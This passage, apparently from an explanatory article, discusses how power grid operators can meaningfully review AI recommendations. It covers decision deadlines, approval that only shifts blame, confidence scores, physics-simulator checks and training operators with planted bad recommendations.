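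Operators can also catch gross errors, as the PNNL participant did. And approval gives someone a clear duty to stop a bad action. That can make people more careful, because automation bias seems to depend partly on accountability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

These advantages don't require the operator to check every number. A computer is better at calculating whether a plan would overload a line, so the operator's time is better spent considering information the computer can't access.

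### When approval comes too late

Checking takes time, and waiting can be dangerous. Mussi and colleagues describe a "Last Time To Decide", the latest moment at which an action can start and still take effect before the deadline:

last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

Suppose an overloaded line will sag so far in 20 minutes that it has to disconnect. A power plant could relieve it but needs 12 minutes to change its output, so the operator has 8 minutes to decide. If the AI takes one minute to produce a plan, and the operator spends four minutes collecting data and four more simulating the plan, she approves it a minute too late.

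Collecting the data can be slow because operators have to search large amounts of information in scattered systems, as Koster (2025) reports from TenneT in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*. A tool that put the relevant data beside its recommendation would make a real check within the 8 minutes more likely.

Utilities can also make the decision earlier. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed operators thinking aloud and found that time pressure rises as an event approaches, while uncertainty falls. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time to study a plan, but the weather forecasts may disagree. The researchers propose that operators prepare different plans for different forecasts and refine them during the day. After a sudden outage, the operator would start from an existing plan and check it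 against the latest data.

When a decision must be made within seconds, people can realistically control it only by preparing in advance. Engineers already do this with relays and remedial action schemes, and an operator could likewise approve a set of actions that software may take if a defined event occurs. That is safer than asking her to approve an unfamiliar action in ten seconds.

### When approval only shifts the blame

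Requiring an operator to approve AI advice can protect the company more than it protects the grid. If she has no time to check the advice, or can't see how the AI reached it, her approval changes little except who gets blamed. An operator who worries about her job may also approve advice she doubts, because if she rejects it and a line trips, she must explain why she thought she knew better, but if she follows it and a line trips, she can blame the tool.

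Approval can even increase risk indirectly. An inattentive operator still catches some errors, but managers may have given the AI the task only because they assumed a person would check its work. Several of the Cognito ratings rest on the same assumption.

European law tries to prevent operators from approving AI advice without reviewing it, through its oversight duties for high-risk AI. A utility can use its records to check whether its own approval step works. The records should show what the operator saw, how long she had, and whether a simulation had finished before she approved. If operators accept 99.8 percent of recommendations in a median of four seconds, the utility can't honestly call that review. A high acceptance rate alone proves little, because the tool's recommendations may be good.

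### Choices, confidence and warnings

One way to keep operators thinking is to show them several options instead of a single answer to accept or reject. GridOptions presents several strategies with evidence for and against each. Its developers expect the approach to reduce both blind acceptance and needless rejection. Both effects are plausible, but the TenneT study did not measure them.

Koster and colleagues go further with a design that lets the operator set limits before the AI looks for a solution. After an outage, she might tell it to consider only one region and to finish within five minutes. When there is more time, she could set the layout of one substation and ask for the best plan that keeps it. To set these limits, she must first form her own view of the problem, which should make a strange answer easier to notice. The researchers have not tested how the design affects operators'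 performance.

A confidence score can help an operator decide where to spend her time if it is accurate. Of 200 recommendations marked as 95 percent certain, about ten should turn out to be wrong. If the utility's records show that 30 were wrong, the score is misleading, and it would be better to hide it until someone has corrected it.

Even an accurate score can become unreliable when conditions change, so the tool also needs a separate warning for inputs unlike its training data. ACAT's developers, for example, trained it on outages in one grid model with a fixed layout. If operators had rerouted power before asking for advice, the tool should have warned them that its training data did not include the new layout. But warnings must be rare enough that operators still read them. Cassiadoro and colleagues note that a major disturbance can already set off hundreds or thousands of alarms.

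### A second opinion from physics

Simulation is the most promising check because it doesn't depend on the AI's reasoning or the operator's mood. For a switching plan, it could work like this:

1. The AI writes its plan in a fixed format, as a list of switches to open or close.
2. A program confirms that each switch exists and that the tool may propose operating it.
3. A conventional simulator calculates the currents and voltages that would result.
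4. The simulator repeats the calculation with each important line or power plant out of service.
5. The operator sees the plan together with any limit it would break.

The fourth step catches mistakes that a person could easily miss. A plan might look good on the screen because it cuts the load on an overloaded line from 110 to 85 percent of its rating, even though losing one more line would push a neighbouring line to 130 percent.

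*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) applies this idea to a language model that writes switching plans in a format existing grid software can check. During training, the researchers ranked the plans with a physical calculation of voltage, so the model learned to favor those with fewer voltage violations. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) finds that checking AI with such calculations is becoming a central design principle in this field. It also argues that operators need to see the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation.

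*Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which describes NREL's control room assistant and its simulator, also calls for rigorous testing and validation of generative AI alongside human oversight.

A simulator is a useful check on AI advice only if its data is right. If both the simulator and the AI treat an open breaker as closed, the simulator will confirm the AI's wrong answer. Simulators can also fail when operators need them most. In the hardest PNNL scenario, with a possible blackout approaching, the simulator could not find a solution, and the participant had only the manual and ACAT. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the organisation that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid went without an effective analysis for hours, partly because an analyst had fixed a data problem and then forgotten to turn the automatic runs back on.

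The screen should therefore show when the last simulation finished and whether it succeeded. If the simulation failed, the operator should treat the recommendation as unchecked, however high the AI's confidence rating.

### Practice without the tool, and with a faulty one

Cassiadoro and colleagues want operators to be able to take manual control whenever a tool fails, which takes practice. Utilities already train operators on simulators, and they could run some of those sessions with the AI switched off. If operators took much longer than they used to, or broke more limits, the utility would know they were losing the skill.

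Trainers could also slip bad recommendations into a simulated shift and count how many the operators catch. Airport security similarly inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. The bad recommendations should range from the obvious, such as cutting off a city for no reason, to the plausible, such as a switching order with two steps reversed. If operators caught 30 independent errors in a row, the 3/n calculation used earlier for relays would give fair evidence that they miss no more than one in ten.

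The result would probably be too optimistic, because operators pay more attention when they know a trainer may be testing them. So if operators missed half of the planted errors even in training, the utility should not count on their approval to make the AI safe on a busy night.
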